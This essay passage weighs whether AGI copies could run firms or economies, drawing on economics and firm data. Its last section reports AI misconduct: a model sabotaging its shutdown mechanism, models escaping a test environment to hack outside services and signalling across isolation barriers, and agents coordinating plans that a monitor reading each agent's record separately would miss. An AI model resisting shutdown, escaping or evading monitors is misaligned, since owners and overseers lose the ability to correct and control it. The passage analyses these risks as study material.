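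As far as anybody knows, computing the best prices centrally is as hard as computing the best plan. Shalizi cited work by Rob Axtell, who found that traders dealing in pairs can get close to prices that balance supply and demand in a time that grows only as the square of the number of goods. A thousand times as many goods then takes a million times as long, instead of 30 billion times. The result depends on who trades with whom first, so it may differ from what an ideal planner would choose. But an AGI only has to do as well as real markets, which don't find the ideal plan either.

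Economies of scale make planning harder, which complicates an argument that starts from them. Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth coat takes the same resources as the first. If every factory has a fixed cost, planners also have to decide which factories to build. With 300 possible sites there are 2^300 combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An AGI could search for a good combination without trying them all, as companies do now, but it couldn't be sure of finding the best. Markets have trouble here too, because large fixed costs tend to produce monopolies.

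### Collecting local knowledge

A faster computer doesn't help if the figures are wrong. A Soviet planning researcher complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling, according to *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016). In *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (Huerta de Soto, 2014), Jesús Huerta de Soto, an economist of the Austrian school of Mises and Hayek, argues that the equations distracted economists from the fundamental question of how planners could obtain practical information from the minds of millions of people.

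Hayek had in mind knowledge such as that a machine is idle or that a cargo ship is about to leave half empty. These facts matter only briefly and to few people. A planning board would receive them only as statistics, which lump together things that differ in quality or location. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

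AI weakens the part of this argument that concerns statistics. A central system could process every delivery note and sensor reading instead of a monthly total. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model of ownership depends on whether local knowledge can be transferred, go through Hayek's examples. They think systems trained on detailed sales data can now hold more information than a shopkeeper has about surplus stock, or about how loyal a customer is to peppermint ice cream.

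AI workers with shared aims would also have no reason to file dishonest reports like the plant manager's. Shalizi said there was no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners about what they have and what they can make. In *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, the economist David Friedman explains why workers in a state firm would lie. The lowest cost at which the firm can produce is not public knowledge, and its workers and managers all gain by inflating costs in ways that make their own lives easier.

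An AI planner would still lack some knowledge, because people may not share what they know if they expect to lose by it, and sensors record only what somebody thought to measure. The economy would also change faster. Hayek wrote that planning would be much less formidable if planners could keep to detailed plans for long periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI agents may create more situations for other agents to consider. If factories revised their plans every hour instead of every month, the central planner would have fresher information but about 700 times as many revisions to process.

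These arguments leave the Austrian objection weaker than it was in 1945. Critics of human planners only had to say that nobody could collect or read the data, but the case against an AGI has to rest mainly on facts that people conceal and facts that nobody knows until somebody tries something.

### Learning what people want

A plan also needs a measure of success. Making more towels eventually means making fewer nappies, so planners have to decide how many towels a nappy is worth. Kantorovich avoided this comparison by fixing the proportions of goods in advance and maximising total output, but somebody still had to choose the proportions.

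*Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, argues that planners also lack knowledge of the preferences of hundreds of millions of consumers. The post is about socialism and industrial policy, not AI, but an AGI planning production would face the same challenge.

For ordinary consumer goods, the AGI could learn what people want by keeping shops and letting customers spend their money as they like. Mises, Lange and Lerner all allowed for consumer choice in a socialist economy. A central AI might also predict purchases better than separate shops could, since it would see every purchase. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Amazon's "anticipatory shipping", which moves goods before customers order them, but caution that such predictions work less well for people with unusual tastes.

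Shop sales can't show whether people would want a product that doesn't exist yet. Lange observed that the television industry created the demand for televisions, and concluded that planners should base long-term investment on policy instead of current prices. That gives planners wide discretion. A private company that guesses wrong about a new product loses its investors' money, and another company may have guessed differently. If one AGI made all such decisions, people would see only the products it chose to try.

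Purchases also give little evidence of how much people value roads, clean air or defence, which people use together. Voters could choose between outlines of a plan, but Shalizi pointed out that whoever fills in the details also makes choices about values. If voters choose more housing and fewer roads, somebody still has to decide whether to build the houses near the railway or near the sea. An AGI could ask every voter and explain the consequences, which no planning ministry had the staff to do, but it would still have to decide between people who disagreed.

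Markets also weigh people's wants, by how much money each person has. Shalizi thought this gave too much weight to the whims of the rich. Better planning technology doesn't determine whose wants count, so a planner could do better or worse than markets by this standard, depending on whom it served.

### Discovering better methods through competition

Competition often solves problems like the untried furnace lining. A rival company tries it, sells at a lower price, and forces others to follow. Mises noticed that state-owned firms in his time made technical improvements because they could see private firms making them. If the state owned everything, its firms would have nobody to copy. Hayek added that producers with the same equipment can have very different costs, and that managers keep costs down only through constant effort.

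For much the same reason, Shah worried about divisions with no outside competitors. Dai answered that a firm with separate accounts for each division could close one whose losses exceeded its value to the others, though he admitted that this value might be tricky to judge. Shah called this a good point. He had imagined each division becoming the only one in its field, which would leave the firm with no alternative if a division performed badly, but he wasn't sure this would happen.

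If one AI did plan all production, separate accounts for each division would reveal much less about efficiency than competition does. Suppose the only tyre division makes tyres for $8 each and charges the car division $10. Its accounts would show a profit even if a rival could have made the same tyres for $5.

Efficient internal prices make the accounts even harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the merged boat company charged itself nothing for engines. If keeping the engine factory open costs 300 a year, the engine division will report a loss of 300 even if it is well run. The company shouldn't close it, because without engines it would lose the 2,500 it earns from boats. Dai's test gives the right answer here, but only because the company knows what the division is worth to it. The accounts still don't show whether the factory could be run for 200.

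One owner could restore some competition by keeping two tyre divisions that use different methods, but it would then pay some fixed costs twice and lose part of the economies of scale that made it grow. Small trials would cost less, though they might miss problems that appear only in full production. Once a trial succeeds, a single owner can introduce the method at every plant at once, whereas a competing firm may keep its method secret or patent it.

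The number of different attempts also matters. If ten firms each have an independent 10% chance of finding a better method, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If ten copies of an AGI all judge the same method most promising and try only that, the chance is 10%. The AGI could assign different methods to different copies, but it would have to keep funding ideas that it expected to fail. In a market, anyone with enough money can back an idea that the leading firms consider foolish.

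Shalizi left innovation out of his first essay because he didn't think he understood it well enough. He thought capitalist economies had been very good at developing new technology, but noted that governments had been closely involved, for example in satellite navigation and microelectronics. He also saw a tension between efficiency and invention, since an economy that devotes every resource to present needs has nothing left for experiments that may fail. An AGI told to maximise this year's output would have little reason to test the furnace lining, so its principal would have to ask it for discoveries as well.

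A country that put all its production under one AGI could still learn from countries that had kept independent firms, much as state firms in Mises's day learned from private ones. If its rivals centralised too, it could compare its methods with theirs, but there would be only as many independent experimenters as countries. A single system for the whole world would have no outsiders to learn from.

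## What data on firms and industries show so far

No firm yet runs on copies of an AGI, but economists have decades of data on information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and the networks that connect them. IT is weaker than AGI, but it also reduced the cost of coordination. Like the telephone in Coase's footnote, it cut costs both inside firms and in markets, so economists couldn't predict from theory alone whether it would make firms larger or smaller. Early studies linked IT to smaller firms, and most later ones linked it to larger firms.

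### Early computers and smaller firms

Thomas Malone and two co-authors argued in 1987 that cheaper coordination of both kinds would generally move activity out of firms and into markets. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues, 1994) tested this idea by comparing American industries on four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Where industries invested more in IT, the average firm later shrank, with the largest decrease two to three years after the investment. In 1999, Lorin Hitt studied 549 large public companies and found that those using more IT came to own fewer stages of production and bought more from outside.

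Industry averages do not rule out other causes. For example, takeovers broke up many American conglomerates in the 1980s and would have done so without computers.

Average firm size can also fall while the largest firms employ a growing share of workers. Suppose an industry goes from ten firms with 100 workers each to two firms with 400 workers each and eighteen with 20 each. The average falls from 100 workers to 58, but the two largest firms' share of the workforce rises from 20% to 69%. *The Headless Firm* predicts an industry of roughly this shape, so average firm size is a poor test of whether AI leads to giant firms.

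### Later software and larger firms

In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023) revisited the question using US Census records of individual firms. The firms were mostly large, with 77 establishments on average, and spent about $6,000 per worker on IT each year. The economists first compared each firm with itself over time to see whether it grew after spending more on IT.

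That comparison can't rule out that firms buy more computers because they are growing. A second method, meant to address this, relies on the share of desk workers in each industry. Industries with many desk workers tend to adopt computers earlier and use them more, regardless of how well a particular firm is doing. The table converts the main estimates into the effect of doubling IT spending per worker, assuming the same relationship holds for a change that large.

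| Method | Employment | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm compared with itself | about 4% higher the next year | about 7% higher |
| Using the industry's share of desk workers | no significant effect | about 57% higher |

Both methods link IT to higher sales, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 57% figure is right only if desk work affects a firm's sales through IT alone. Banks and software companies have many desk workers and may have raised their sales for other reasons. The evidence on employment is weaker. When the economists compared changes over three to five years, the effect on employment disappeared, while the effect on sales only weakened.

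Economists say that a firm has "scale without mass" when its sales grow faster than its workforce. IT seems to make this possible by letting a firm copy a good routine to many places. In 2002, the American pharmacy chain CVS found that a fault in how it filled prescriptions was driving customers away, and it used software to introduce a better process in 4,000 pharmacies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms investing more in IT also opened more establishments and entered more local markets and industries. IT's effect on sales increased with firm size and was statistically distinguishable from zero only among larger firms. In a revised version of their paper, they model a firm that copies the routines of its most efficient establishment to the others.

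But copying a routine is different from coordinating people. CVS's cost of designing the new process didn't depend on how many pharmacies used it, and a pharmacy in Ohio didn't need to consult one in Texas. So the result is better evidence for the first step of Dai's argument, that many industries have large economies of scale, than for his claim about conflicting aims.

The early and later results may differ because firms needed years to reorganise their work and retrain their staff before they benefited from IT, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They also point to the spread of company-wide systems that put stock, accounts and personnel records in one place, which made internal coordination cheaper. But the 1994 study compared industries and the 2023 study followed individual firms, so the difference in method could explain part of the change.

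### Software that rivals can't buy

*Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2020) links rising concentration to proprietary IT, meaning systems that firms build for their own use. American firms spend about $250 billion a year on such software. Bessen estimates that it accounts for most of the growth in industry concentration since 1980, and that the top four firms in each industry gained disproportionately. A 2017 version of the paper also linked the use of these systems to larger plants and to higher productivity and profit margins among the top four firms than among the rest.

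The method based on desk workers is modeled on Bessen's work, so his results and those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues could share a flaw and shouldn't count as two fully independent confirmations.

His emphasis on proprietary systems also supports Hadshar's view at least as well as Dai's. If a leading retailer wins customers with software its rivals can't buy, it has a capability advantage. The same software might also make the retailer easier to coordinate, but a rival that could rent it would get that benefit too. The effects of proprietary software may therefore be a poor guide to AI that anyone can rent, though a better guide to AI that a leading firm keeps to itself.

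French data bear more directly on the link between size and coordination. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, studied why falling IT prices might favour large firms. A 2019 version of the paper reports that larger French firms used more IT relative to their other inputs than smaller firms in the same industry. This held for both hardware and software, and for firms ranging from a few workers to tens of thousands. Their slides suggest this is because IT improves coordination across many different tasks, and large firms have more tasks to coordinate.

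A fall in the price of IT helps large firms more when IT makes up a larger share of their costs. Suppose a small firm spends 2% of its costs on IT and a large one spends 6%. If the price of IT halves and both buy the same amount as before, the small firm's costs fall by 1% and the large firm's by 3%. The large firm can then cut its prices further and take customers from the small one. In France, the cost of using IT equipment fell by more than half relative to other capital between 1990 and 2015.

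Lashkari and colleagues put these relationships into a model of the French economy and lowered the price of IT by as much as it actually fell between 1990 and 2007. The model produced about half of the observed rise in the market share of the top 1% and top 5% of firms. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the rest of the rise needs an explanation other than cheaper IT.

The economists also don't commit to coordination as the reason large firms use more IT. They mention that firms tend to standardise their products as they grow, which may itself require a lot of IT. But if coordination is the reason, their result fits the information costs that Patel expects AI to reduce. Buying computers didn't give the employees of French companies the same aims, yet the largest companies still gained market share.

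### A century of rising concentration

Corporate concentration in the United States began rising before computers existed, so computers can't have started the trend. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. Since the early 1930s, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1% of corporations has risen from 70% to 97%, and the share held by the largest 0.1% from 47% to 88%. In manufacturing, the 100 largest firms held around 20% of assets in 1909 and more than 50% by the 1970s.

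Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and faster in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. In a 2021 draft, the same economists reported that concentration rose most in the industries and periods with heavy investment in research and IT. This would fit a general pattern in which new technologies, including computers, favour large firms. But Kwon and colleagues also list other economists' rival explanations, including weak competition policy, low interest rates and slower population growth. They argue that any full explanation has to cover the whole century and the differences in timing between industries.

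These figures support Dai's conclusion less than they first appear to. A hundred years of advantage for large firms doesn't establish that a firm would benefit from being the only one. The largest 1% of corporations contains many thousands of firms, so the group can gain share without any one of them becoming enormous. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the very largest firms, such as the top 20 in the economy, tend to find weaker trends. They quote an earlier economist's observation that being relatively large seems to have benefits, although people may have exaggerated the advantages of giant size.

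In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that sales had become more concentrated within most American industries since 1982. Firms with more than 5,000 employees had 28% of American jobs in 1987 and 34% in 2016. The economists think these job shares understate the rise of the leading firms, many of which have high sales and few workers.

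Weak enforcement of competition law could produce the same trend. Autor and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators were tougher on large firms, and because the American industries that became more concentrated had faster growth in productivity and innovation. They still think weak enforcement may matter in some industries, such as healthcare.

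One of the mechanisms they propose complicates the argument that firms shrink when markets become cheaper to use. If the internet makes it easier to compare prices and quality, customers move to the best producer, which then grows. Suppose a town has five plumbing firms and residents pick one more or less at random. If an AI agent can tell each resident which firm does the best work for the money, most of the work may go to that firm. The market would be cheaper to use, but one large firm could replace five small ones. Coase's comparison between doing a job inside a firm and buying it from another firm doesn't address this effect on which firm gets the customers.

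The evidence conflicts on whether firms are becoming broader. Autor and colleagues found that leading firms had become more specialised in their main industries, which would count against a single firm doing everything. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms investing in IT entered more industries, and Hoberg and Phillips found that American firms had widened their range of activities.

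Some researchers dispute that concentration has risen in recent years. *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (2021), by Robert Atkinson and Filipe Lage de Sousa of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses Census data for 2002 to 2017. It reports that only 4% of American industries were highly concentrated and that the share with low concentration had grown by about 25%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, by contrast, report that the top four firms' share across the private sector has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

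The method of averaging across industries can greatly change the measured trend in concentration. Suppose the top four firms' share rises from 30% to 40% in an industry with sales of $900 billion, and falls from 50% to 40% in one with sales of $100 billion. The simple average stays at 40%, but the sales-weighted average rises from 32% to 40%. The choice of years also matters, because data starting in 2002 leave out any rise in the 1980s and 1990s.

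### Cookies, satellites and chain stores

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe retail cases in which a head office used IT to take over local decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and whether to call in extra staff. It also scheduled free samples based on forecasts of how many customers would pass. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make one.

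Walmart applied the idea on a much larger scale. From 1987, it connected its stores to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through what was then the largest private satellite network in the country. Managers there could see almost immediately what each store was selling, and they chose what each one would stock. By 1991, a system called Retail Link was generating orders for individual stores. Walmart's market share rose from 9% in 1987 to about 30% around 2000.

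These cases support the claim that making information easier to gather and process allows more central control. Both companies still had human employees with their own interests, and head office gained control because it could see and process more information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose the cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't show how common such changes were.

Walmart also used Retail Link to share live sales data with its suppliers, which it mostly left as separate companies. The technology helped Walmart run thousands of shops, but it also made buying from outside suppliers cheaper. Walmart became a far larger retailer without having to own the factories that made its goods. IT can therefore help a company expand its main business while giving it little reason to take over its suppliers.

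Broader figures show the same trend. According to studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, single-store businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the four largest retailers' share at less than 15% in the 1970s and more than 40% today. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, reports a rise from 30% in the 1990s to above 40% in the 2010s, but its figure is an average across retail industries.

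Concentration can rise nationally even as customers gain more choice locally. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent grocer, and a chain then opens a shop in every town and takes half the trade. The largest firm's national share rises from 10% to 50%, but each town now has two grocers instead of one. Kwon and colleagues accept that concentration in particular local or product markets may fall as large firms expand into more of them, and they don't treat their figures as a measure of market power.

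Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growth of "roll-ups", in which investors buy many small businesses of the same kind, such as opticians or car washes, and combine them. Purchases that add a business to one the investors already own rose from 43% of private-equity buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. Software that lets one office handle bookings and payroll for fifty car washes may have encouraged this, but so may cheap credit. Common ownership also doesn't prove that the businesses coordinate better than before.

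### The first results on AI

AI might repeat the history of IT, but the best-known studies of firms cover much weaker systems than those of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina et al., 2024) measured how much American companies invested in AI during the 2010s by counting employees with AI skills on their résumés. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value. This growth was strongest among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

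Babina and colleagues tested whether AI caused the growth by using firms' ties to universities that produced many AI graduates, since firms with closer ties could hire AI specialists more easily. The link between AI and growth remained. Most of the growth seemed to come from new products, so the study supports the prediction that firms would get larger, but not that cheaper coordination would be the cause. The companies also hired more people as they grew, unlike firms in the "scale without mass" pattern.

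Large firms were also quicker to adopt AI. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran et al., 2024) analysed a Census Bureau survey of the technologies firms used in 2017. Fewer than 6% of firms used AI, but those firms employed just over 18% of workers, and most very large firms used it in some way. This may mean that AI was more useful to large firms, or just that only they could afford the specialists. If cost was the obstacle, small firms should catch up once they can rent a capable model by the month. If large firms still benefit more from the same models, the cause must be something about size itself.

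Experiments with language models show effects on individual workers and small teams. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and new or less skilled workers gained most. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers, so it passed on know-how that only a few people used to have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model depends on this kind of transfer.

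*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. If one person can do work that used to need two, that work no longer requires coordination between them. But a large company could use the freed staff time to run more projects, and a small one could use AI to do without a department, so the trial doesn't support either prediction about firm size over the other.

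The extreme case of this trend would be the "one-person, billion-dollar" company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the model failed to make a profit and made some "comically bad choices". If an AI learned to run a shop well, either a chain or a thousand separate owners could copy it cheaply.

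### Faster work in an unchanged organisation

A company that gives AI tools to its staff usually keeps its departments, managers and approval procedures. Suppose a software team spends 40% of its time coding and 60% reviewing code, testing it and agreeing on what to build. If AI makes coding three times as fast and changes nothing else, the team finishes about 36% more features. Even if coding took no time, the team would finish only about 67% more.

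The gain could be smaller than this, because code that is quick to produce may take longer to review when nobody on the team wrote it or remembers why it works as it does. If reviewing and related work took 20% longer, the gain would fall from 36% to about 17%. A team like this could produce much more code without finishing many more products.

A shortfall of this kind wouldn't prove that coordination was the bottleneck. Customers may not want more features, or the easy features may already exist. To find out, researchers would have to record how long finished code waits for a decision and whether the delay falls when AI does the reviewing. Even if people waiting for one another did cause the delay, productivity figures for human teams with AI tools couldn't settle the matter. Dai's supporters could take the delay as evidence for their view, since their argument is about what happens once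 people are no longer involved. Critics could reply that the AI copies in recent experiments also lose time combining their work.

Employees who use AI tools also keep their own interests. A manager can use AI to write a more persuasive case for a budget she doesn't need, and head office can use it to check her case. Neither use shows what would happen if copies of one AGI did both jobs for the same principal. Employees' use of AI tools is better evidence on whether information costs fall, although employees still have to read and act on what the tools produce.

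### Which measurements could separate the views

Employee counts would be a misleading measure of firm size. *The Headless Firm* predicts that AI will let large firms operate with fewer people and let many small specialists enter the market. Both changes would make firms look smaller by headcount. The giant firm that Dai imagined might have trillions of dollars in sales but only a handful of employees, so it would be classified as small if measured by jobs alone.

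Sales are a better measure, and the views predict different things about who sells what to whom.

| Measure | If shared aims make firms larger | If AI makes markets cheaper | If capability gaps matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of the largest firms | Rise in most industries | Fall where knowledge changes quickly, although a few intermediaries grow | Rise where one firm has much better AI |
| Work bought from other firms | Falls | Rises | Could go either way |
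| Industries where every firm can rent the same AI | Still become more concentrated | Small specialists gain | Change little |

*The Headless Firm* also predicts that unbundling would change the whole distribution of firm sizes. In the United States, the proportion of firms with more than *n* employees is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^ζ, where ζ is close to 1. If ζ is exactly 1 and the smallest firm has one employee, one firm in 10,000 has more than 10,000 employees. Unbundling should raise ζ, and if it rose to 1.1, about one firm in 25,000 would be that large. Researchers would need to repeat the calculation with sales, for the reason above, and do it separately for each industry, because the paper doesn't predict unbundling in all of them.

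Two further predictions are that, in a mature market of AI agents, adding a supplier should cost about the same however many there already are, and total coordination cost per task should stay steady as the market grows. Companies rarely record what they spend on coordination, so these figures would be harder to collect than firm sizes. They would show more directly whether markets had become cheaper to use, but to predict firm size, researchers would also need to know how much cheaper coordination within firms had become.

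Outsourcing statistics can also mislead, because they can count renting AI as outsourcing. Suppose a furniture maker sells $100 million of goods and buys $60 million of materials and services, so it adds $40 million of value. If it replaces $10 million of wages with $10 million of AI rented from a developer, its purchases rise to $70 million and its value added falls to $30 million. The firm would appear to have outsourced a quarter of its work, even though the same managers still made all the decisions. Researchers would have to distinguish renting AI from handing over control of a task.

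The last row of the table comes closest to a direct test. Researchers could compare industries where every firm rents similar models with industries where the leaders use models that nobody else can get. If concentration rose only in the second group, that would support Hadshar's explanation. If it rose in both, economies of scale or coordination would be a better explanation, although large firms might still benefit from having more data to give the AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose related tests of whether firms that adopt AI move decisions towards headquarters, and whether AI-intensive industries become more concentrated or give local managers less freedom.

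IT seemed to make firms smaller for more than a decade before economists linked it to larger firms. If companies again take years to reorganise around a new technology, AI's early effects on firm size could be the opposite of its later ones.

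## Whether doubts about alignment would stop people handing control to one system

Even if one AI could run a large firm or an economy more cheaply than people can, somebody would have to put it in charge. The saving Dai predicts depends on the copies serving their principal, which his post assumes. An owner who can't check whose aims the copies serve would be rash to let one system control everything she has, however well it did in trials.

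Hadfield and Koh compare this difficulty to incomplete contracts in the theory of the firm. A developer can't specify a reward for every situation, just as a café chain can't write every duty into a manager's contract, so nobody knows exactly what training has taught an AI to pursue. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. In another experiment, after researchers trained a model to put security flaws into computer code, it advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin. These were older models in artificial settings, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current system would misbehave in ordinary work. But the second experiment shows that narrow training can change behaviour in unrelated situations, which an owner might not think to test.

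### What a handover puts at risk

A small calculation with invented figures weighs this doubt against the gain. Suppose an owner's assets are worth 1. If she hands them to one AI system and it serves her, they become worth 1 + *g*. With probability *p* it doesn't serve her, and she loses a fraction *L* of them. On average, the handover pays if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*

If *g* is 30% and she could lose everything, she gains on average from the handover as long as *p* is below 23%. Few people would accept a risk near 23%, because losing everything hurts far more than a 30% gain helps. Economists often represent this attitude with logarithmic utility, under which halving someone's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps.

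| Share of assets lost if the AI is disloyal | Highest acceptable *p*, judged by the average | Highest acceptable *p*, with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 90% | 25% | 10% |
| 99% | 23% | 5% |
| 100% | 23% | 0% |

An acceptable risk of zero is too strict for real decisions, since people take small risks of death for modest benefits. Still, with logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether the owner would have anything left. The relevant *p* also covers the whole period in which she can't take control back, and a 1% annual risk compounds to 26% over thirty years.

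How much an owner could lose depends on how much she hands over. A haulage company that lets an AI run one of its ten depots can compare that depot with the other nine, and can send in experienced staff from them to take it back. If the AI runs all ten, nobody outside the system knows what a depot should cost or how to run one, and the AI keeps the accounts. A disloyal system would also have a reason to behave well while it controlled little, so a good record at one depot is weak evidence about what it would do with ten.

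To put this into the calculation, let *s* be the share of the assets that the owner hands over, and suppose that a disloyal AI costs her a fraction *s* of whatever it controls. Her average net gain is then

(1 − *p*)*gs* − *ps*²

With *g* at 30% and *p* at 20%, handing over everything gains her 4% on average, but handing over 60% gains her 7.2%. Handing over everything is the best choice only if *p* is below about 13%. In this example, she would still delegate a great deal, but doubts about alignment would stop her from letting a single system run everything.

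### Paying to watch the copies

An owner who doubts that copies of an AI share her aims can monitor them, as firms now monitor employees. But Dai counted monitoring and auditing among the costs that shared aims would remove. The owner has to keep paying those costs, even if the copies are loyal, unless she can tell that they are.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the workloads it covers, though the figure varies a lot between them. In the system it describes, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that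 it was a false alarm.

If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running AI, and AI makes up half of a firm's costs, total costs rise by 10% and a 30% gain in output per dollar falls to 18%. If AI is the firm's only cost, the gain falls to 8%. However, a fixed rate applies equally to large and small firms, so it makes AI less profitable without limiting a firm's size.

Monitoring would limit a firm's size if the cost of monitoring each AI copy rose as the firm grew. This could happen if copies acting together did things that no single copy did alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In security tests that OpenAI ran later that year, its agents also found ways to communicate across the barriers meant to isolate them,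 according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately may miss a plan spread across hundreds of records, and the number of combinations to check grows much faster than the number of agents.

Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. Some machines are faulty and copy themselves too much, and people can't always tell them from the rest. In every stable outcome the faulty machines take over, until machines produce only machines and people have nothing to consume. A firm that made every copy from one stored original would give such faults less chance to spread, but a fault in the original would then be in every copy.

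### Many copies, one mistake

A loyal system can also fail badly if all its copies make the same mistake at once. Suppose a firm has 100 factories, and each has a 1% chance of a disastrous error in any year. The firm should expect one disaster a year, whether or not the errors are linked. If they are independent, the chance of five or more in the same year is about 0.3%. If all the factories share one model and always fail together, each year has a 1% chance of a disaster at all 100 factories and a 99% chance of none.

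Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "Flash Crash" as an example of linked mistakes. It wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made it worse.

A shared system can do harm even without a sudden shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each of them used before. Suppose two firms each hire one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate. If each firm's recruiter independently has a 60% chance of spotting her, one of the firms hires her 84% of the time. If both firms use the same algorithm with a 70% chance of spotting her, one of them hires her only 70% of the time, because whenever the algorithm misses her, both firms do.

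*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 paper on AI forecasting, summarises the worry as perfectly correlated errors among institutions that use the same model. That is true of a scoring formula that sees the same applicant twice. Copies of an AI agent, however, work from different contexts, so they would share errors caused by their weights but not errors caused by a misleading document that only one of them had read.

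An owner could use models from several developers instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives. On questions with three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a harder set of questions, mostly with ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

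This also makes it harder to use one AI to check another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, it overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the models' agreement was error.

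Some of the measured agreement between models may arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. They should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has an independent 60% chance on the rest, the figure is 76%. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that allowing for difficulty removed much of the excess agreement in earlier results, and in some cases reversed it.

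Their method can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the questions it affects as difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies.

An owner suffers the same loss whether models fail together because they were trained similarly or because the task is hard for every model. A differently trained model would help in the first case, but in the second, another supplier adds cost and little safety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so a firm might get variety without losing accuracy. It would then have to verify the aims of each model, whereas it has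 to verify only one if it uses copies.

Hadshar doubted Dai's argument partly because of shared vulnerabilities and lost innovation. A message that tricks one copy into releasing a payment may work on every copy with the same weights. Ordinary software already has this weakness. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, including those built on three popular pieces of web software.

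Lost innovation would be harder to notice, because an owner won't see the products her firm failed to invent. It would also lower the gain *g* rather than raise the risk *p*, so it is unlikely to frighten anyone into keeping control.

### Delegation without one big decision

Firms can delegate one task at a time, so the choice in the calculation may never arise. Suppose the owner's firm has a hundred departments and each decides for itself whether to use the AI. With *p* at 20%, a department that delegates gains an average of 24% of its assets, after allowing for the chance of disloyalty. Its own expected loss is 20% of its assets multiplied by the share of the firm already under AI control, so the loss is at most 20%. Every department therefore delegates, and the AI ends up running the whole firm. The owner would have done better to delegate only 60% of the firm, but no department counts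 the extra danger its choice creates for the others.

Taking control back also gets harder over time. After a few years, a depot that stops planning its own routes will have nobody left who can plan them.

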